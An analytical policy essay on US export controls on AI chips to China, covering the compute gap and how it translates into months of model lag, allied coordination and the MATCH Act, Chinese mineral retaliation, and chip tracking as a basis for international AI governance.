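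Rented computing capacity abroad was already becoming scarce. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS had begun to map China's legal rentals by August. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) then described a quota that required Nvidia's partners abroad to reserve 51% for non-Chinese customers. The black-market price of a rack of B300s, a recent Blackwell chip, had climbed to $2.8 million. Buyers paying that much would presumably buy more chips if they could get them at the normal price.

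Some Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This lets them benefit from another company's compute without having its chips, but American companies and officials are trying to stop it. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the restrictions on chips and distillation together could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Because both tightened in the same months, it will be difficult to tell which caused any slowdown in 2027.

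Some Chinese analysts expect the gap to last. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang says in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) that it "could persist for quite some time", and points to the cost of large training clusters. He thinks China could match or perhaps beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available.

### Training and running models on Chinese chips

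Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's more easily for running models than for training them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs working together, while the finished model can run on a few (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). A developer can therefore run many separate copies of a model on chips that would be hard to combine into one reliable training cluster.

The public evidence from 2026 fits this pattern. DeepSeek has released the weights of its V4-Pro model, and the open-source project vLLM Ascend lets customers run it on several kinds of Huawei Ascend hardware, but this does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train it. In mid-2025 CNAS knew of only two notable Chinese models that developers had trained on Chinese chips. There is still little evidence that leading developers have since moved their largest training runs to such chips.

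DeepSeek may be preparing to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, under a reported plan described in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). Even if each chip matched an H100, they would amount to less than 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. They would still be enough for a serious training cluster, and Harithas argued at CSIS that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips in one place.

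So far, the largest American sites are well ahead by that measure too. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

### Tencent's model and the permitted H20

In November 2024, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large and said it had trained the model on H20s, which strengthened the case that Chinese developers could train leading models on the chips they were allowed to buy. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) explains, from the published code, how Tencent did it. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, and did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. It also spread the model across many GPUs with Microsoft's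 DeepSpeed software. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory, more than the usual H100 had, made this easier.

Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software had eroded the American advantage and that thresholds based on hardware were futile. But they compared Hunyuan-Large mainly with other models whose weights anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the result did not show that Tencent had caught up with the best closed models. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but measured by total processing performance (TPP) it is about 15%. The lower figure makes Tencent's engineering more impressive, but a developer would need far more H20s than H100s for the same training run.

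Since then, restrictions imposed first by the United States and then by China have made the H20 an unreliable source of compute. The United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in 2026, but they had halted by late November. Meanwhile, American developers adopted the same software methods as Tencent and used them on better chips. In 2026, the Chinese developer closest to the frontier was trying to obtain Blackwell chips.

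### How long a delay the compute gap should cause

A simple calculation shows how a large shortage of compute can produce a lag of only months. Suppose the leading laboratory has D times as much compute as its follower, and better algorithms divide the compute needed for any given capability by g each year. The follower can match the leader's present model once algorithms have become D times as efficient:

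lag in years = ln D ÷ ln g

With D = 10, the lag is 2.1 years if g = 3 and about seven months if g = 60. Barnett cites estimates of g that span this range, so the uncertainty about algorithms matters more than the uncertainty about China's share of compute. Wang puts D, the ratio between the two countries, at about seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine.

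The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays the same while it waits for better algorithms. In fact, Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If both laboratories' compute grows at that rate, h, the follower catches up with any fixed level sooner:

lag in years = ln D ÷ ln (g × h)

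| Lag in months | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 7, compute constant | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| D = 10, compute constant | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| D = 7, compute growing 3.3 times a year | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| D = 10, compute growing 3.3 times a year | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The observed gap of six to nine months fits well with the last two rows, but this is not strong confirmation, since so many values of g would fit. Still, a short lag in models is compatible with a sevenfold shortage of compute, so nobody can infer from the lag that chips don't matter.

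The calculation also treats the national ratio as the ratio between two laboratories, and assumes that both spend the same share of their compute on training and get new algorithms at the same time. If the leader keeps its methods secret for some months, the lag grows by up to that many months, while distillation shortens it.

Better algorithms do not close the gap, because the leader uses them too. Suppose compute stays constant, the follower starts at 1 and the leader at 10 (D = 10), and better algorithms triple both figures each year (g = 3). The follower reaches 10 after 2.1 years, but by then the leader has reached 100 and is still 2.1 years ahead. The follower can catch up only by getting a larger share of the compute, finding methods that the leader lacks or copying from the leader's models.

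The gap could also widen. Parrack argues that as AI systems do more of the research, whoever has more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments, and so improve its algorithms faster. If the leader's algorithms improved fourfold each year and the follower's threefold, a tenfold advantage would become nearly eighteenfold in two years. This would require the leader to keep its discoveries from spreading, which has been difficult in AI so far.

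### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Part of the American advantage in compute would exist even under free trade, because American companies have more money to spend. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Private investment in AI that year was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out state funding. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

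Nobody has measured how much compute China would have without the controls, but the formula can estimate their effect on the lag under different assumptions. With compute growing 3.3 times a year, each doubling of the follower's compute shortens its lag by 1.6 to 3.6 months, depending on g. The controls therefore account for roughly two to four months of the lag if Chinese developers would otherwise have twice as much compute, and three to seven months if they would have four times as much.

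By the same method, removing smuggled and rented chips would cut ChinaTalk's total for China by slightly more than half and add about two to four months to the lag. The November rule on remote computing could therefore have a noticeable effect if BIS enforces it, but it would not stop China from reaching the frontier.

A shortage of compute affects the use of AI more than the quality of the best model. A developer with a seventh of its rival's compute and the same algorithms can run only about a seventh as many copies of the same model. Chinese companies might therefore match an American model within months and still be unable to offer it to as many customers or use it for as much research. This is a more direct effect of the controls than the lag in test scores, and model rankings do not measure it.

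### When every exported chip is a transfer

Normally, a fab can fill a Chinese order by using spare capacity to make an additional chip, but in 2026 it usually cannot. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that production of AI chips has become the tightest limit on new data centres, so a chip sold to China is one that an American or allied company does not get.

TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced nodes was about three times what the company could produce, and he did not expect supply to catch up until 2027. A new fab takes two to four years to build. Memory is also scarce, partly because manufacturers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. Renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, even though the chip is now old.

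When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved production capacity at TSMC from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, which OpenAI, Google and others had ordered. If the Chinese sales had gone ahead, those customers would have received fewer chips or waited longer.

Moving new compute from the United States to China changes China's supply much more than America's. If the United States receives 78 of every 100 units and China receives 10, moving one unit reduces American supply by 1.3% and raises China's by 10%. China's gain is therefore a stronger objection to such sales than the harm to American buyers.

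Since January 2026, BIS has required a certificate of sufficient American supply for sales of H200-class chips to China, which is meant to keep those sales from taking supply away from American customers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the certificate covers both delays to American orders and the diversion of foundry capacity from American users. Total shipments to China also may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. IFP notes that BIS gave no method for judging whether a sale diverts chips, and proposes counting a sale as diversion if it takes stock American customers would have bought and so delays their orders. While fabs are full, that test would rule out most new production for China but would allow the sale of finished H200s that no American customer wants.

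CNAS's argument applies only while the shortage lasts. Even if TSMC catches up in 2027, memory could still limit production. The head of SK hynix has said the memory shortage might continue until 2030.

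## Allied cooperation and Chinese retaliation

BIS can decide which Nvidia chips go to China, but it shares control of the rest of the supply chain with the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Export controls on that part of the chain work only while the governments involved agree to maintain them.

### Who controls what

| Government | What its firms supply | Its own restrictions |
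|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All EUV and most immersion DUV machines | Licences for advanced chipmaking equipment since 2023 |
| Japan | Other DUV machines, etching and deposition tools, lasers for lithography | Licences for 23 types of equipment since 2023 |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | General powers over listed goods and some buyers; the specific limit on HBM is American |
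| Taiwan | Most leading-edge AI chips and their packaging | Some China-wide limits on advanced chips; Huawei and SMIC on its own restricted list since June 2025 |
| United States | Chip designs, design software, many fab tools, parts of ASML's machines | Product lists, the Entity List, the foreign direct product rule, limits on help from Americans |

The Dutch rule is based on an article of the European Union's dual-use regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods on public security grounds. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its rule to two older DUV models that the United States had been licensing, so ASML now applies to the Dutch government for licenses to export them. Japan based its rule on a 1949 foreign trade law, and neither country's rule singles out China.

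CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* compared allies' export control powers in early 2025 and found no equivalent of the U.S. foreign direct product rule. The EU has no list of barred customers, so it has to use sanctions law to target a particular company. Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Japan can therefore refuse SMIC a listed machine, but it has much less power to block an unlisted part based on which fab will receive it. The allies could also try to add items to the Wassenaar Arrangement's common list, but that takes up to three years and needs the consent of every member, including Russia.

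Weak laws explain only part of the gaps. CSIS notes that allied governments can generally add chips and tools to their own control lists, as the Dutch and Japanese did in 2023, so willingness and enforcement matter too.

The widest gap between American and allied controls in late 2026 concerns the servicing of machines already in China. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and KLA may not service equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron may, even when their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine, and their staff work full time inside the fabs, calibrating tools and replacing worn parts. *Lithography War* (2026), by the pseudonymous lithography specialist @lithos_graphein, cites an estimate that an end to ASML's servicing would affect 350 advanced lithography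 machines.

Some experts think the machines would then be useless within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and the fabs could hire them directly. Parts would be a greater problem, because a DUV machine regularly needs a new laser. These lasers usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan, and a Chinese supplier would have to match them.

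### Why substitutes make a coalition fragile

Each exporting country would like China to go without a sensitive machine, but each also profits if it sells while the others refuse. Suppose countries A and B can both supply the machine. The order would bring a profit of 10, which they split if both sell. If China gets the machine from either, each country suffers a security loss it values at 6. These numbers are invented, and each cell in the table gives A's result first.

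| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **A sells** | 4, −6 | −1, −1 |

A does better by selling, whether B refuses (4 instead of 0) or sells (−1 instead of −6). B faces the same choice, so both sell and end up with −1, although each would have got 0 if both had refused.

A sole supplier would also gain 4 by selling, so being the only source does not by itself make a country a reliable partner. But the United States could keep it from selling with a single bargain worth slightly more than 4, in money, market access or military protection. With two suppliers, each would need more than 5 to refuse even if the other sold. The total would exceed the order's entire value of 10, and the arrangement would still fail if either government changed its mind.

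The difference remains if governments value the security loss more highly, at 12. A sole supplier would then refuse without any inducement, because selling would leave it with −2. Two suppliers would refuse only if they trusted each other, because once B sells, A gets −7 by selling too and −12 by holding back. Toshiba Machine reasoned much like this when it learned that French firms were already selling to the Soviet navy's suppliers.

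The model roughly fits the real cases. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Etching and deposition tools have several foreign suppliers, and Chinese fabs bought them in large numbers.

### Coercing the allies

The foreign direct product rule replaces the inducement with a penalty. If the penalty lowers any seller's payoff by 7, A gets −3 by selling alone and −8 by selling alongside B, so A does better by refusing whether or not B sells. The threat is hard to make credible because Washington would have to punish ASML by cutting it off from American parts, and Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona fabs have nowhere else to buy EUV machines.

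The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would make the penalty close to automatic. Under the version introduced in April, the State and Commerce Departments would have 150 days, which they could extend once by up to 90, to persuade the allies to stop selling and servicing the listed equipment. They would then have to certify for each ally either that it had adopted matching controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that country's equipment, including items with any American content. An ally could have those rules lifted by adopting equivalent ones. The countrywide ban would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC.

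The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026) describes the bill's targets as "chokepoint" tools that adversaries cannot build themselves. Fairness is another motive. ChinaTalk reports that an allied company can earn up to 25% of its income from servicing tools in China, while its American competitors earn nothing from such work.

The Dutch government rejects the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He objected that the bill covers tools that cannot make AI chips, and promised to resist it even if Congress passed it (Xinhua, 2026, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*). He was seeking support from the European Commission, France and Germany, and a Reuters report cited in *Dutch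 pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) said the options include countermeasures. In December, IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

The obvious precedent is the Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982, which ended within months when President Reagan withdrew his sanctions. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and because the MATCH Act mainly threatens the sales of a few companies, whereas Europeans in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security. But the Dutch foreign ministry's main worry is that the bill reaches beyond American borders, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch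 government could maintain that objection even as China becomes a smaller part of ASML's business.

In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*). The Dutch still seem willing to coordinate their controls with Washington as long as they make their own licensing decisions.

### What China can withhold

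China can change the payoffs too. If it punished each refusal to sell with a loss of 3, a sole supplier facing the American penalty of 7 would get −3 whether it sold or refused. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned early on that siding with Washington would "not be without consequences".

The Netherlands came under Chinese pressure in late 2025 over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. After the Dutch government took control of major decisions at the company, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. The dispute concerned Nexperia's management rather than ASML's exports, but it showed how quickly China could hurt a European ally by withholding simple chips.

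The most important difference from the Soviet case is that Western factories now depend on China for parts and refined metals. The Soviet Union had fuel and raw materials to sell, but Western factories did not depend on it in this way. The Chinese government has cultivated that dependence. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping called on China to "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" as a deterrent against foreign embargoes.

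China has so far relied mainly on minerals to retaliate. *Chained to China*, by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, pairs most of the following measures with American ones.

| Date | Chinese measure | American action it followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, used in radar chips and optical equipment | Chip controls of October 2022 |
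| October 2023 | Licences for graphite | Chip controls of October 2023 |
| August 2024 | Licences for antimony | Talks with allies on chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Chip controls of the same month |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | New tariffs |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 |

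The Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with controls that also covered goods made abroad, copying the foreign direct product rule.

Chip controls caused only some of China's restrictions. The April 2025 measure, which did the most to disrupt American and European factories, was a response to tariffs. China also restricted some battery technology in 2025 without an obvious American provocation. It would probably have used its mineral leverage in the trade war even without the chip rules, but those rules gave it something to ask for in return.

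### Chips for magnets

In late May 2025, with rare earth magnets running short, Washington stopped sales of chip design software to China. It lifted that ban in early July, after China agreed to speed up rare earth licences. Within two weeks, Washington also agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said publicly that the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets.

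A broader truce followed a meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea that autumn. China suspended its October controls and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended these suspensions to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The identical dates leave little doubt that each government now ties its suspension to the other's.

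China has also suspended until 27 January its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The licensing requirements for seven rare earths were never part of the truce and remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strongest magnets for electric cars and missiles. China can therefore slow shipments of these rare earths at any time without announcing a new measure.

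Both sides have kept imposing narrower restrictions during the truce. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 organisations, including Alibaba and BYD, to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies (Squire Patton Boggs, *Dueling lists*). In November BIS issued its rule on remote computing ten days after extending the truce.

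### What trading does to a security control

When a government relaxes a security control in return for something else, it shows the other side that the control is negotiable. The next time China wants a chip rule changed, it has reason to restrict exports of a mineral first. The USCC also warns that American officials may hold back from new measures for fear of retaliation, an effect that would not be visible in the regulations.

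Trading away export controls also affects allies. Washington asks the Netherlands to give up sales because the machines are dangerous in Chinese hands. If Washington then sells its own restricted goods in exchange for magnets, the Dutch may reasonably conclude that the danger is smaller than Washington claimed. In the payoff example, lowering the perceived security loss from 6 to 3 raises A's gain from selling alone from 4 to 7, which exactly cancels the American penalty.

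There is still a case for trading some controls. American factories needed the magnets, and a government can only bargain with a control it is willing to relax. Two of Washington's 2025 concessions were also limited, since the H20 was already a weakened chip and the Affiliates Rule was only weeks old. The United States did not offer to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. The concession on design software is harder to dismiss because Allen's account of the 2022 strategy treats the software as one of the chokepoints, but Washington had cut it off only a few weeks earlier, probably to gain leverage. A government loses little by trading away a control it adopted for leverage, but other countries may then find it hard to tell which of the remaining controls are really about security.

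Congress could keep some export controls out of negotiations with China by writing them into law. ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act, a bill that would do this, to the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which kept arms sales to Taiwan out of President Carter's negotiations with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said of another law on China that as a negotiator he is "happy to refer things to the Hill". A president could still enforce the law loosely, however, and China might retaliate no matter which branch of government had acted. The act would also strain relations with the Netherlands, which has promised to fight it.

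### Which dependence is easier to escape

China's leverage has limits too. Its advanced fabs run on ASML machines that ASML still services, and the maker of its new DUV machine is waiting for Japanese parts. A complete mineral embargo would give the allies a strong reason to cut off both the servicing and the parts, and would unite governments that now disagree. Beijing's conduct is consistent with concern about these risks. Squire Patton Boggs reads the June measures as limited retaliation, meant to avoid the faster economic separation that China says it does not want. But Beijing may instead be saving its strongest measures for the negotiations over a lasting trade deal.

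Each time a country restricts mineral exports, it also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers. China was supplying more than 90% of Japan's rare earth imports when it cut them off in 2010. Japan then spent about $1.2 billion on foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and substitutes. China's share has since fallen to 60%, a drop of about two percentage points a year.

Replacing Chinese minerals has been slow, but Japan was the only country that made a serious effort. Minerals should be easier to replace than lithography machines, because companies outside China already know how to mine and refine them. Most stopped, or never started, because Chinese producers were cheaper. Governments can overcome that with subsidies or guaranteed prices, whereas money alone has not given China a working EUV machine. Rare earths can also be stockpiled, and they don't need the seller's engineers to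 maintain them, as lithography machines do.

China has worked to keep its advantage in rare earths. After finding in 2010 that smugglers were undermining its controls, it cut the number of producers from over 100 to six by 2016. Policy thus concentrated the rare earth industry, as high costs had concentrated chip-making. The ten American companies China listed in June 2026 include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two firms central to Washington's plan to make magnets at home. Cutting them off from Chinese inputs is similar to the 2022 American rule that denied components to Chinese toolmakers, since both measures try to stop a rival from building its own supply.

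Even with new mines and refineries, the United States would remain vulnerable in other supply chains. According to the USCC, China makes about half of the world's printed circuit boards, which hold the chips in nearly every electronic device, and may supply up to a quarter of the active ingredients in American medicines, directly or through India.

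## Whether denying chips is a model for governing AI

CoCom and the controls on China since 2018 were mainly meant to keep technology from a rival. Many advocates of compute governance also want governments to know where AI chips are, limit the largest training runs, and eventually check that other countries are keeping an agreement on AI. These aims rely on the same chokepoints as denial but require using them differently.

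| Aim | What it needs from a chokepoint | Nearest precedent in export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips to a rival | Every capable supplier refuses for as long as the lead matters | CoCom; the refusal to sell China EUV machines |
| Tracking chips | Few fabs, all reporting what they make, and records that follow each chip after its sale | The 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan on supercomputer sales |
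| Limiting training runs | Knowledge of nearly every large cluster and of what its operator does with it | Resident staff and monthly accounts for large computers sold to the Soviet bloc |
| Verifying an agreement | The rival's consent to inspection, and no large hidden source of chips | None |

Tracking chips depends less than denying them does on who controls the chokepoint, and more on how many factories there are and whether inspectors can enter them. If China built a fab as good as TSMC's and let inspectors count its output, tracking could continue even though denial had failed.

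The record of export controls contains much more evidence on denial than on the other aims, and the evidence on those is mostly discouraging. Japan's trade ministry believed Toshiba Machine's false paperwork. The Bucy report expressed doubt that even a diligent inspector would notice a customer using its computer for weapons work. The early supercomputers are the more encouraging case, but they resemble a large training cluster, not a single AI chip.

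### Counting chips at the factory

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may one day want to halt or slow frontier AI and should keep the means to do so. The plan would stop dangerous models from being trained, because containing them afterwards would be far harder. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres.

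This works only if nobody has a large stock of unregistered chips. New AI chips come from a handful of fabs, where inspectors could count them. Chips already sold are harder to find, and smuggled ones may have left no records. Barnett therefore calls the concentration of chip-making "a governance asset that should be actively preserved", partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. At a minimum, governments should allow exports of this equipment only to countries likely to accept verification later. On this view, the controls are useful even if they never slow China's AI, because they limit the number of fabs that inspectors would have to watch.

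In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and several small ones may be able to work as one.

The problem of older chips shrinks with time, at least as a share of the total. If governments began counting new chips today and the world's AI compute kept growing 3.3 times a year, everything sold before the count would make up about 3% of the total after three years. But a small share can still be a dangerous amount. The number of chips that a training run needs is:

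chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds available)

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 American order required developers to report, needs about 8,000 H100s for a year. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, so a little over 1% of them would be enough for such a run.

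### Tools for following chips, and which of them exist

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip from its manufacture to its destruction. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. None of them is Chinese, so the registry would not cover Huawei's chips. Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 monitoring and enforcement tools in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and places registries among those that need engineering work but no new research.

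Location checks are further along. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives 10 milliseconds after the query was sent comes from within 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The weak point, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

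On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from signal delays and data about the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those GPUs are probably less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Malaysia from Beijing, but not one building from its neighbour. Smugglers will not enrol their chips, so the check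 works by showing that a known customer no longer has the chips it bought.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress may attach to the annual defence bill, would make such checks a legal requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The rule would apparently not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. The department could choose among inspections, statements from companies and location signals. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly objects that owners who know when one of the bill's "periodic" inspections is coming can move chips beforehand.

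The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement weakens the association's objection, at least for location checks.

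Governments have made less progress on reporting by data centres. The 2023 American order covered operators of clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and imposes extra duties on the developer. In April 2026, Ansari found that these rules relied on companies' own figures, and that no government had an independent technical way to check them.

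The BIS rule of November 2026 focuses on the customer by requiring data centre operators to know how much compute they provide to Chinese companies. Its threshold equals about 760 H100s, which could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year. Although the rule was written to enforce denial, it in effect monitors for training runs of about the size that concerns the European Union.

The most far-reaching conditions would be built into the chips themselves. A chip could count its own operations and stop at a limit, or need a renewed licence to keep running. No government yet requires this of AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and then four years to become widespread. If serious work began in 2027, they would be common between 2032 and 2035. In Ansari's scenarios, chip-making becomes too dispersed to support such mandates sometime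 between about 2032 and 2036. Those dates are rough, and China's lack of a working EUV machine suggests the later one, but either date would leave little time to spare.

Congress is not moving quickly to add off-switches to chips. Foster's original proposal included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. A later draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process and left limits on performance to a future study, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

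### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of compute governance often take nuclear technology as their model. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, covers dual-use goods that each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have at most three, and some have only one. By that count, chips should be easier to control than dual-use nuclear goods.

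Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, members may export nuclear material and processing equipment only to countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the chip agreement, countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if a new international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

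The comparison with uranium is weakest after chips are sold. Companies sell millions of AI chips, and a few thousand can be enough for a serious training run. Chips contain no rare material whose supply a government could monitor, and they emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. A trained model is also a file that anyone with access can copy.

Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed quantity to look for. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount won't change much because it depends on physics. AI has no such figure, because the compute needed for any given capability falls every year.

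Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they become outdated. Belfield argues that a country cannot reach the frontier by stockpiling chips, since it must keep buying new generations to compete. This holds for a country that wants to lead, but one that wants only a fixed capability can keep using its old chips, and better algorithms will make them more useful.

The number of manufacturers may matter less than agreement among governments. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, even though dozens of companies can make some of the equipment. Most countries accepted nuclear inspections in return for benefits such as access to civilian nuclear technology. The chip controls have offered China no comparable bargain, which makes them more like CoCom than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear system also took time to develop. The IAEA began work in 1957, and its members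 took about thirteen more years to agree on a model for full inspections.

### How denial and oversight get in each other's way

Denying a country chips gives it a reason to build a second supply chain that no outsider can inspect. It also encourages smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest to find. Unrestricted supply, by contrast, puts large numbers of chips in countries that may later refuse to let anyone count them.

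Supporters of denial reply that it makes later oversight simpler. Scher and Thiergart note that if compute is kept in fewer countries, fewer governments have to join an agreement. They add that if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, Washington could govern frontier AI through domestic law for a time, without any agreement. Belfield concedes that an agreement restricting chips would encourage smuggling, more efficient algorithms and domestic supply chains. But the existing controls already do that, and Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was small and Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". The judgment on smuggling has not held up, but the one on self-sufficiency still looks right for EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, though less so for finished AI chips.

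Critics reply that a government can threaten to withhold only what it still supplies. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while lax ones let evasion continue. The H200 is a small real-world test. When the United States allowed sales on conditions after years of denial, Beijing restricted purchases, so it apparently valued protecting its own suppliers more than conditional access. However, the conditions had little to do with AI safety, and Beijing might have protected Huawei anyway.

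CSET's old proposal to withhold chip-making machines from China but supply it with chips would ease the conflict. China would have fewer advanced fabs of its own, and most of its chips would come from factories where someone could count them. Barnett favours controls on equipment too, but wants small buyers everywhere to rent computing power instead of owning chips. A rented chip stays in a known building, and its owner can see who is using it and cut them off.

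By that reasoning, the November rule on remote computing will push Chinese companies toward chips that are much harder for outsiders to monitor, a drawback its supporters seldom mention. Rented chips were these companies' only large source of compute located outside China, and companies that lose access to them will look for Huawei chips or smuggled ones. The United States had made little use of the chance to monitor the rentals, though, since BIS started to map them only in 2026.

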